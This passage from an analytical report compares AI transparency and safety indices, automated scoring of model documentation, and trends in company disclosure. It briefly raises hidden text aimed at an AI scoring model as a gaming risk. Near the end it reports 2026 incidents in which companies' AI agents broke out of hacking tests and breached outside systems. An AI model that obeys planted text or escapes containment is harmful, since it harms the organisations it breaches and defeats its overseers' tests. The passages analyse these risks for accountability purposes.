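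Part of that gap must come from differences in what the instruments cover. The index scored Grok 3 and has many questions about data and computing power. Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI's documentation for the later Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which their weights favour. But a machine that scored too generously would produce the same pattern. People would have to label a sample of the same documents to show how much each cause contributes.

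Xu and colleagues tied their scores more closely to evidence. They studied 26 models that can write code, on 20 ethical topics such as consent, licensing, wages and energy use. For each document and topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions that required increasingly specific evidence, and it had to quote a passage for every yes. Automatic checks then rejected some answers that the quoted passage didn't support. The answers determined the score, out of 5, so a reader can trace it back to the quotations.

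Xu and colleagues evaluated the language model on 230 human-annotated pairs of document and topic, compared with 1,447 pairs in the whole study. If the true agreement rate were 85%, that sample would be large enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

The main finding is that scores depend on which documents the machine reads. The average score was 1.77 when it read only the model cards, and 2.82 when it also read the documents that the cards and their metadata refer to. In one case, an existing tool that lists a model's components reported that the energy use of OLMo 2 7B was missing. The tool had correctly identified the model's technical paper, which gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for the main stage of training, but hadn't read it.

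Reading only the cards also distorted comparisons between releases. The cards alone showed 14 large declines in disclosure from one release to the next and 7 large improvements, while the cards and linked documents together showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Even with the linked documents, between 58% and 85% of the models had no evidence on working conditions, fair wages, legal employment, culture, and philosophy and religion.

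Following links introduces other errors. Developers often publish one document for a whole family of models, and Xu and colleagues found evidence attached to the wrong model or version. Human scorers face the same problem, but those who accepted IBM's figure for an older Granite model made a decision that others can dispute. A machine could make the same substitution without flagging it.

### More companies, more often

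In 2025 the transparency index team and the companies prepared reports in May and June, and the team scored them in July and August. Companies replied in August and September, and the index came out in December, seven months after the cutoff date for the models it covered. A machine could shorten the preparation and scoring considerably, but it could do little to speed up the companies' replies.

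A program could also run every week and catch changes that an annual edition misses, such as when xAI dropped capability thresholds from its safety framework in August 2025. It doesn't need a company's cooperation either. Mamirov and colleagues' program used public documents to score Microsoft, which declined to take part in the transparency index.

But a program can find only what companies have already published. On about 20 of the 34 upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that companies first made public in those reports. An index run entirely by machine would probably give nearly every company a zero on those indicators and would lose the questionnaire that prompts companies to disclose more.

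Human checking would also limit how often an index could appear. Monthly scoring of the 23 companies that the index team contacted in 2025 would produce 27,600 items a year, too many for people to review each one as the team did. Reviewers could check just the doubtful items if the agent's confidence figures were reliable, but Wan and colleagues don't report whether they were.

Frequent editions would make trends harder to read in one respect, because language models are replaced every few months and a new one may judge the same documents more strictly. To tell whether a company's disclosures or the scoring had changed, the team would have to rescore the old documents with each new model. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) argues that automated scoring remains opaque to non-technical users unless they can see safeguards such as several judges or varied prompts.

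### A company's own model as the judge

The index assessed Anthropic on Claude 4, so the agent's model was searching for disclosures about itself. The counts show no obvious favouritism. The agent found extra information on 13 of Anthropic's indicators, the average for the six companies, and missed information on 9, close to the average of 8.

Bias would matter more if the machine awarded the points, especially on borderline answers. A model biased towards its maker might, for example, have given Anthropic the point for data deletion, which the human scorers withheld. One run with one model can't test for this, but running the same task on models from several companies would show whether each scores its own developer more generously. A vote among them would also stop any single model from deciding a score, although most of the companies that make the strongest models are themselves being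 scored.

### Writing for the scorer

Wan and colleagues publish the agent's full instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test. A company can also run a draft model card through the same instructions and reword it until it scores a 1. Mamirov and colleagues go further and offer companies a live dashboard that shows on which topics they lose points.

An index does some good if a company responds by running a missing safety test and publishing the result. But the company could instead just add a paragraph with the right words, and a machine scorer makes it easy to try dozens of wordings. Indicators that require a number or a named supplier should be harder to game than those that require only a description, because a company has to reveal something specific to meet them. A company could even hide text addressed to the scoring model in a web page. Requiring a quoted passage for every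 point, as Xu and colleagues do, would help people spot this if someone reads the quotations.

Mamirov and colleagues recommend that companies publish their documentation in a standard format that software can read. This would reduce search errors, since the 100 Hugging Face model cards they examined had 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone. Companies would still have to fill in the fields. Hugging Face already has a field for carbon emissions, but Xu and colleagues found it missing from all 26 model cards they examined, even though technical papers gave emissions figures.

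## Has transparency declined?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the index, announced the 2025 result as a decline in AI transparency, and Help Net Security reported it in similar words. However, the description of the 2024 release in the index's public data repository already included the claim that "transparency is on the decline", although the average had just risen by 21 points.

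Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, most clearly Meta and OpenAI. But about two thirds of the fall in the average score comes from scoring a different set of companies. The other third reflects real changes in disclosure, new questions, and changes in who filled in the answers.

### What changed between editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
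| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Reports written by the companies | None | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators kept unchanged from the edition before | – | 100 | 9 |

Wan and colleagues name four possible sources of the 2025 decline: different indicators, different companies, different ways of reporting, and different disclosures about different flagship models. They control for the change in companies by comparing the nine they scored in both years.

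The indicators changed the most, with 55 new ones and 36 revised ones. It isn't clear whether these changes raised or lowered scores overall. The team made some points harder to earn, for example on reproducible evaluations, and others easier, by narrowing questions to the five largest data sources and supplying example answers.

On balance the new list probably lowered scores. By 2024 companies had seen the old questions twice, and many of their staff had spent months discussing them with the team. The nine returning companies lost 6.1 points on average. With no change in openness, they would still have lost that much if their pass rate on the 55 new indicators was 11 percentage points lower than on the questions these replaced (6.1 / 0.55). That is a modest difference for questions that companies were answering for the first time.

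The models changed as well. In 2024 the team scored OpenAI on GPT-4, Google on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta on Llama 2. In 2025 it scored them on o3, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. The comparison is most awkward for Mistral, which lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights, to Medium 3, which customers can use only through Mistral's service.

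### Why the average rose in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, so the rise can't come from new questions. But in 2023 the team searched for public information itself, while in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, in which they could disclose information they had never published.

In 2024, developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in scores to this. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, close to the averages for 2023 and 2025. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, the new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

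Much of the new information concerned three topics. Several companies revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. Others explained how they enforce their usage policies. Several also clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but easy for a company to disclose.

The rise was also uneven. The six companies that the team has scored in every edition gained 108 points in total between 2023 and 2024, including 50 for AI21 Labs, 29 for Amazon and one for OpenAI.

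The improvement was real in that the public could read things in May 2024 that it couldn't read before. But companies had published much of this information in answer to one questionnaire about one model, and they had to do the work again for the next model to keep their points. This makes 2024 an unusually high starting point for measuring a decline. Between 2023 and 2025, the six companies gained about 7 points, although the team rewrote most of the questions during that time.

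### The same companies, year by year

The table gives the scores of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2023 scores and most of the 2024 scores are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
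| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Average of the six scored every year | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

Meta's score dropped 29 points from 2024 to 2025. Wan and colleagues give that figure in one passage, but in another they give 23, which is the drop from 2023 to 2025.

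With these scores, it is possible to split the 17-point fall into three steps.

| Group | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58.0 | |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.7 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Stability AI left the index after 2024. Their scores that year averaged about 63 and included the highest, 85, while no returning company had scored above 75. Microsoft and Stability AI didn't take part in 2025, and the index's team left out developers that hadn't released a model that year.

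The newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, and adding them accounts for almost half of the fall. They may have disclosed just as little in 2024, when nobody scored them, so their low scores aren't evidence that transparency declined.

The four newcomers could still be worth counting, because if more people now use models from secretive companies, the typical user knows less about the model they use than before, even if no company changed its practices. But the index doesn't weight companies by how many people use their models, and the team chose all four newcomers itself.

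The remaining 6.1 points are the average loss among the nine returning companies. IBM's gain of 31 points offsets much of what the others lost. The average score of the other eight fell from 54.3 to 43.5. The median of all nine, which is less affected by a single high score, fell from 55 to 41. Four of the nine (AI21 Labs, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral) lost more than the 6.1-point average.

Seven of the nine companies scored lower, but that count alone isn't decisive. If each company had been as likely to rise as to fall, seven or more would have fallen about 9% of the time. The sizes of the changes are more informative. A harder list of questions would lower everyone's score, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap between IBM and Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 a year later.

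Meta lost 8 points on how it built the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on what happens after release. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on how it built the model. Writer gained 16 points, 11 of them on what happens after release. Among the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

### Who wrote the report

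All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral didn't, so the index team compiled theirs from public documents. Those two companies' scores fell by a combined 42 points, and the net drop across all nine was 55.

The other seven wrote their own reports both times. Five of them scored lower and the median fell from 56 to 41, but the average barely moved, from 56.0 to 54.1, because the remaining two pulled far ahead. This is the fairest comparison available, since the companies and the reporting method are the same both times.

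Of the thirteen companies scored in 2025, the seven that prepared their own reports average 54 points, and the six whose reports the team prepared average 25. Among those six, according to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to their draft scores and average 39. The four that did not respond average 18.

This gap probably has two causes. A company that fills in the form can publish facts that no outsider could have found, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that refuse to fill it in may also be more secretive in general.

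To separate the two, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something the team would have found anyway, such as model weights, terms of use or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, a gap of about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. On that evidence, more than half of the 29-point gap may come from differences between the companies and the rest from the questionnaire. This estimate is rough at best, because it rests on only six indicators and every company passed two of them.

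Anthropic is a useful case because the index team compiled its report in both 2023 and 2025, and its score rose from 36 to 46. Anthropic scored 51 in 2024, when it wrote its own report, so the 5-point drop since then could easily come from the change of author. Wan and colleagues say they can't tell whether Anthropic put more or less effort into transparency in 2025, since its staff spent a lot of time on the team's questions.

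Mistral's 37-point drop is too large to explain this way. It lost all its points on the upstream indicators, and the team's own search would have found the answers if Mistral had published them in a technical paper.

Falling participation is itself a sign of declining transparency, because answering the questions is a form of disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues report that participation fell from 74% (14 of 19 companies) to 30% (7 of 23). This comparison overstates the decline, because the team contacted more companies that had never taken part, such as Apple and Nvidia, and none of them agreed.

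Of the 14 developers that wrote reports in 2024, the team contacted at least eleven again. Seven of those eleven, about 64%, agreed to take part, while Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not. Losing four earlier participants matters for a voluntary exercise, but the loss is smaller than the fall from 74% to 30% suggests.

### Disclosures that companies withdrew

The best evidence of decline would be a company that answered a question one year and declined to answer it the next. Nine indicators were identical in all three editions, which makes this comparison possible. Wan and colleagues use them to illustrate how disclosures changed, but don't add up the points.

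Anyone could do this, since the team publishes every company's score on each indicator. It would take 162 scores (nine companies, nine indicators, two years). The result would still be imprecise, because if 16 of the 81 pairs of scores had changed, chance alone could produce a net change of up to about 8 points in either direction, or 10% of the total.

The examples themselves vary in strength:

- **AI21 Labs** reported in 2024 that its training data came to 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). In 2025 it gave no figure. It also stopped reporting its compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
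- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- **Amazon** promised in 2024 to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it doesn't publish a versioning protocol for its Nova models.
- **Meta** published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of request the model should treat as risky, including terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar list anywhere else.

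AI21's case is the strongest, because the company knows how much data it used and had previously disclosed it. OpenAI's is equally clear but matters less, because its use of Azure was already publicly known.

Meta's missing technical report matters most because a single report can answer dozens of questions. Meta also lost points on the stages of training, the aim of each stage, and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. Outsiders can test Llama 4 because its weights are public, but they can't tell from the weights how Meta made it.

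Another of Wan and colleagues' examples is less convincing. In 2024 Meta said that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. The team counts this as a partial loss. However, chip-hours are more useful for estimating energy use, which can't be calculated from the number of chips alone. At the 700 watts that Meta gives for each chip, they come to about 5,200 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other overheads.

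A company can also become vaguer without losing points. In 2024 AI21 said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and the score didn't change.

OpenAI's documents also became less detailed about how it enforces its rules. Its system card for GPT-4 described human reviewers, automated classifiers, and a sequence of warnings, suspensions and bans. The card for o3 is much sparser, and in the passage that Wan and colleagues quote, OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to generate certain images. OpenAI may still use the same enforcement system, even though the newer card describes it in less detail.

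Some evidence suggests that transparency has increased. On protecting model weights, only 5 of 16 companies earned any points in Wang and colleagues' study of White House commitments, while 8 of 13 earned the point in the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues say that some of them made new disclosures because of the index. The two studies scored different companies under different rules, so the size of the change is uncertain. IBM put its model's test results on seven types of harm directly in its 2025 report, so readers can compare them without finding another document.

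Answers also became longer and more uniform in 2025, partly because the team told companies to write self-contained answers. Some of the extra text is refusals to answer in fields that companies used to leave empty. A refusal at least shows that the company considered the question.

There is also some evidence from outside these scores. Help Net Security, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that companies have moved towards releasing models through controlled services and rarely publish their training code. That fits Mistral's switch to a closed flagship, but it is evidence about openness more than about transparency.

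### Changes in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute changed its index much less between its last two editions. The Summer 2026 edition has two new indicators, one new reviewer and one new company, Mistral.

The two new indicators alone could explain all of the small drop in OpenAI's score, from 2.31 to 2.28. If a reviewer weights the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain equally, a company that scores 2.0 on the seven older ones and 0 on the new ones would see its domain score fall by 0.44 and its overall score by 0.07, more than twice OpenAI's drop.

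Adding Mistral lowered the average here, as adding a company did in the transparency index. The nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition average 1.27, while the eight other than Mistral average 1.39. Comparing the average across editions would require leaving Mistral out.

xAI took a clear step back in transparency by not answering the institute's survey. But the number of companies that answered stayed at five, so at least one must have answered this time that hadn't in Winter 2025.

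The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their safety commitments. The companies published the weaker versions, so an index that counted only disclosures wouldn't necessarily show a decline.

### The effect of the new disclosure laws

No transparency score yet shows what the new laws have done, because the December 2025 edition still seems to be the newest.

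Wan and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act probably had little effect on that edition's scores. Companies wrote their reports in May and June, before the Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026.

The EU published its Code of Practice halfway through the team's work, so the code can't have caused much of its signatories' 11.2-point lead over the other companies. IBM accounts for most of that lead. Without IBM, the signatories average 37.9 and the non-signatories average 33.8. The code has had some influence on what companies' documents cover, though. Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which the code names as a major risk.

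Wan and colleagues expect the clearest effect on training data. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, whether or not they signed the code. The team's questions on data follow the EU's template for this summary. If every company earned all 17 points for data acquisition and data properties, the average score would rise by about 12.5 points.

The actual gain will be smaller, because the summary doesn't cover everything the team asks about and a company can publish one with little detail. The AI Accountability Lab, for example, gave Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite only a C+. In 2025, Amazon earned two of the 12 points for data acquisition and none for data properties, so its score on those 17 indicators in the next edition could show whether there was an effect.

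## Where the indices agree and where they clash

An index is hard to compare with its own earlier editions because the questions and companies keep changing. Two indices also differ in their questions and companies. But if two teams using different methods rank companies in much the same order, that order probably depends less on either method.

### Eight companies, two rankings

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index.

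| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
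| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With *d* for the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* for the number of companies, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. Both indices rank the same company higher in 23 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight companies.

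That is strong agreement, but it is based on only eight companies. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about 3% of the time, so there is probably some real agreement. Its size is much less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.96. Swapping the ranks of DeepSeek and Meta, which are one point apart on transparency, would raise the correlation to 0.86.

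Most of the agreement also comes from the top of the table. Both indices put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first three places, but among the other five companies the correlation between the indices is only 0.2.

The indices also cover different periods. The transparency index covers flagship models as of May 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence until June 2026. In between, companies released new models and rewrote their safety policies. The institute's previous edition came out in the same month as the transparency index and covers seven of the eight companies, all except Mistral. Its ranking matches the transparency ranking about as well as the Summer 2026 ranking does, with a correlation a little over 0.7, compared with 0.75 for the same seven companies in Summer 2026. But the biggest mismatch in the earlier edition was xAI, which came last of the seven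 on transparency and fourth on safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has since dropped from fourth to seventh place and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth. A large mismatch between the two rankings can therefore appear or disappear in about seven months.

SaferAI's ranking adds little because it covers only five of the eight companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had no safety framework to score. SaferAI's ranking of the other five has a correlation of 0.9 with the safety index and 0.7 with the transparency index. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, five would correlate with a given ranking at 0.9 or better, so even the higher figure could be luck. SaferAI and the transparency index also both rank Amazon, and including it lowers their correlation from 0.7 to 0.54.

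### DeepSeek and IBM

DeepSeek accounts for half of the table's total of 18 and for three of the five pairs of companies that the indices rank differently. The correlation between the indices across the other seven companies is 0.93.

DeepSeek earned its transparency points mainly by describing how it built its model. Wan and colleagues gave it three of the four points for basic facts about the model and four of the nine for computing power, which put it third of thirteen on that topic. It disclosed the length of the final training run, the hardware used, who owned that hardware and how it divided computing power among its teams. None of the safety index's 37 indicators covers a model's architecture, training data or computing power, so these disclosures earn it no points there.

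DeepSeek disclosed least on the topics that both indices cover. On one index, it got one point out of five for risks, one out of five for safeguards in the model, and none for monitoring after release. On the safety index, it failed four of the six domains and got a D- in the other two. Both teams therefore found that DeepSeek says little about safety, but they differ in how many other topics they score.

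DeepSeek responded to its draft transparency scores but didn't answer the institute's survey. Companies that respond tend to score higher on both indices, so this may also explain part of the gap between DeepSeek's results on the two.

Transparency scores leave out some of what safety scores measure, as DeepSeek and Alibaba show. The two companies got the same result on 88 of the 100 transparency indicators, and of the other 12, DeepSeek earned nine and Alibaba three. Yet Alibaba's safety score is almost twice DeepSeek's. The institute credits Alibaba with doing better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, disclosing more than its peers about how its models may act against their developers' wishes, and having safety teams at two levels of the company. It lists no such progress for DeepSeek.

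IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three companies on transparency, have no safety grades. The institute selects companies mainly by how capable their models are, and IBM's small models for businesses don't qualify. The comparison above therefore covers only companies that scored between 14 and 46 out of 100 on transparency.

Adding IBM alone would put the correlation across nine companies anywhere from 0.25, if IBM came last on safety, to 0.85, if it came first. A low grade is quite possible. IBM earned all five transparency points for risks by publishing results on harms such as explicit content, violence and leaks of personal data, but the institute's reviewers look for tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking and self-replication, which IBM has less reason to run on a small model.

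### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have faced the same problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

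Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** the agencies look at different things. One counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** the agencies look at the same thing in different ways. One judges how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits over labour practices.
- **Weights:** the agencies disagree about how much each thing matters.

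To separate the effects of measurement, scope and weights, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weight each agency gives to each category. These estimates reproduced the published ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, so the researchers could work out how much disagreement would remain if agencies used the same categories or the same weights. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. The results were similar with data from 2017 instead of 2014, and with another organisation's list of categories.

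Nobody can do the same calculation for the AI indices yet, though the three causes are easy to find. The calculation requires scores for each category from every rater, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only domain grades. It also requires far more than eight companies.

The indices probably clash mainly because they cover different topics. By a rough count, only about a dozen of the transparency index's 100 indicators have a close counterpart among the safety index's 37, including those on system prompts, whistleblowers, bug bounties, watermarks and outside testing before release. The safety index covers none of the 34 upstream indicators, which concern data, computing power and methods. The transparency index does not cover lawsuits, lobbying or plans for superintelligence.

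Indices that cover the same topic can measure it differently. The institute's bug bounty indicator measures whether a company rewards outsiders for finding safety problems in its models. Anthropic has such a programme, but Wan and colleagues gave the company no point because it doesn't disclose key terms. Both teams can be right, since the institute checks whether a programme exists, while Wan and colleagues check whether the public can read its terms.

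Safety frameworks offer a better test, because the institute's reviewers and SaferAI's scorers used the same list of topics. Among the five companies they both scored, they ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They disagreed on the order of the other two. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The panel may have cared less about wording, or it may have read newer versions, since both companies have updated their frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety research, scored Google DeepMind far above Meta.

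Raters who rank developers in the same order can still give them very different scores. SaferAI and the panel both rated Anthropic's framework highest, but SaferAI gave it 34% and the panel gave it a B-, which is worth about two thirds of an A. The panel assessed a different version, but it was the one that the institute says weakened the company's commitment to pause.

Weights matter less, as they do for ESG ratings. Giving every large topic in the transparency index equal weight changes the ranking of the eight companies only by moving Meta ahead of DeepSeek. That swap raises the correlation with the safety index to 0.86, but it happens only because a single point separated the two companies.

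Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, often called a halo effect, in which a company that an agency scores highly in one category tends to get high scores from that agency in the others. After controlling for company and category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Expert panels seem more prone to it than yes-or-no coding, because a reviewer who admires a company's research may be more generous about its governance. Anthropic leads five of the institute's six domains, which could reflect a halo effect or better performance in most areas.

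The eight AI companies' scores have a correlation of 0.84 when calculated from the scores instead of the ranks, as the ESG figures were. This doesn't show that AI indices agree better than ESG ratings do, because with eight companies the true correlation could be as low as 0.3. The ESG agencies also agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. AI safety indices rely heavily on policies, committees and commitments, which are closer to governance than to emissions data.

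Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against resolving disagreements between ESG ratings by adopting a single method, because a standard would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage researchers from improving it. They also find that ratings that disagree still carry useful information, especially about stock returns. The argument against a standard applies even more strongly to AI, where the transparency index team replaced 55 of its 100 questions in a single edition because the technology had changed. An easier improvement would be for each team to publish its scores by indicator, so that readers can see whether two indices disagree about a company or measure different things.

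### Shared sources

Agreement between indices is stronger evidence when the teams work independently, but these teams are only partly independent. The institute takes its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence behind its own ratings. For its existential safety domain, the institute starts with AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers and missing companies. Two of the four sets of safety benchmarks it uses come from Stanford CRFM, which also produces the transparency index.

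The institute's reviewers set their own grades rather than copying SaferAI's scores. The shared material also has a limited effect on the overall ranking. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the eight companies stay in the same order, except that xAI and DeepSeek might swap places. The Stanford benchmarks measure model behavior and don't bring transparency scores into the safety index. The institute's summary of related work covers only the first two editions of the transparency index, which suggests its staff didn't use the 2025 scores.

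The indices overlap more in their sources, since all three teams read the companies' frameworks. If a company exaggerates in its framework, all three teams can make the same mistake. If it tests thoroughly but publishes nothing, all three will mark it down. The rankings may therefore agree partly because the same companies write clear documents. An international assessment that cites two of these indices shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

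The institute's Current Harms domain relies most on evidence that companies don't write themselves, so it is a useful check on the transparency scores. Among the eight companies, the transparency ranking correlates at 0.91 with the Current Harms grades, the highest of the six domains. Its correlation with Information Sharing, which sounds much more like transparency, is 0.75, and with Safety Frameworks it is 0.71. This suggests, but only weakly, that companies that disclose more also do better on outside evidence. Letter grades produce many ties, and changing one grade could reorder the domains.

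### Language and home country

The nine American companies in the transparency index average 43 points, and the four from elsewhere average 35.5. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may explain part of this gap. Their English searches on Google may miss some documents, especially those on what happens after a model's release. The whole team is based in the United States, and some indicators may fit American or Western arrangements better. For example, a Chinese company may work with its government in ways that an indicator on government coordination doesn't cover. To reduce the problem, the team's Chinese speaker ran an extra round of searches about Alibaba and DeepSeek.

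The overall scores show no clear penalty for being Chinese. Without IBM and Writer, the American average falls to 31, while the two Chinese companies average 29. Neither Chinese company wrote its own report, so the fairest comparison is with the three American companies whose reports the team also compiled, which average 25. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on all 19 indicators for usage data, impact and monitoring after release, but so did xAI, whose documents are in English.

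For Alibaba, the team's own search and its AI agent's search differed on 32 of the 100 indicators, compared with an average of 21 across the six companies. This suggests that Alibaba's information was harder to find, possibly because of language. For DeepSeek, the searches differed on 20 indicators, close to the average.

Language bias in the transparency index can't explain why DeepSeek ranks so much higher on transparency than on safety. If the team missed five points' worth of Chinese documents, DeepSeek's true score would be 37, which would put it above OpenAI and widen the clash. Correcting a similar bias in the safety index would narrow the clash by raising DeepSeek's safety score. The institute's briefing on Chinese law is meant to prevent such bias, but it can't make up for tests or policies that a company hasn't published.

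### Scores and the break-ins of 2026

None of these comparisons shows whether a high score goes with careful conduct. Events in July 2026, the same month as the institute's grades, seem to suggest that it doesn't. Both involved the two companies with the highest safety grades, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April.

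The institute's reviewers couldn't have taken this into account because their evidence closed on 3 June, after Anthropic's first breach but before the company disclosed it. Even the highest grade was only a C+, so the grades didn't imply that such events wouldn't occur.

The harder problem is that the public sees only some of the incidents. A company's reported number depends on how many risky tests it runs, how often models break out, and how many of those cases staff notice and publish. Suppose one company runs 1,000 risky tests, models break out in 1% of them, and staff notice and publish eight of the ten cases. Another company runs 50 tests, models break out in 4% of them, and staff notice one of the two cases but don't publish it. The first company has eight incidents on record and the second has none, although the second company's models break out four times as often.

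Companies score higher on the safety index for testing and openness, so the top companies would probably report more incidents even if their models were no more dangerous per test. They also build more capable models. The institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human help. A weaker model from a careless company might never break into anyone's systems.

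Disclosure doesn't explain everything, though. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the public would have learned of it whatever OpenAI's policy on openness. Victims can also report break-ins by models from low-graded companies, if they notice them and can tell whose model was responsible. The incidents do show that the safeguards of the two companies involved failed to keep agents inside a test, but they are poor evidence about whether those companies are more or less careful than xAI or DeepSeek.

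ESG ratings have the same weakness. Berg (2025), a short summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that they will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome to check them against. A credit agency is visibly wrong when companies it rated highly default. An equivalent check for AI companies would need an outside body to run the same containment tests on every company's models, or a law requiring every company to report its break-ins in the same way.

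The institute's new indicator on major safety incidents covers publicly reported cases and how the company responded. If reviewers mainly count cases, a company that publishes its failures will look worse in the next edition than one that hides them. Reviewers can avoid this by giving more weight to the response, including how quickly the company told the people affected and whether it let outsiders investigate.

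## Using the scores as secondary evidence in international assessments

Governments commission international assessments to learn what researchers know about AI, but many of their questions concern companies that no assessment team can inspect. Two came out in 2026. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In July, a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly had created in 2025 published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

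### What the two assessments cite

Bengio and colleagues discuss at length what companies withhold and how they manage risk, but they don't name any disclosure or safety index in those sections. The UN panel's central chapter, on what the evidence shows, doesn't cite one either.

Both teams do use secondary evidence on other subjects, especially Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics. The UN panel also cites the OECD.AI index and includes a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines roughly 40 tests of AI models into one scale.

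| Assessment | Secondary source | What the authors take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Stanford's AI Index, 2025 | The United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024, and China 24.2% |
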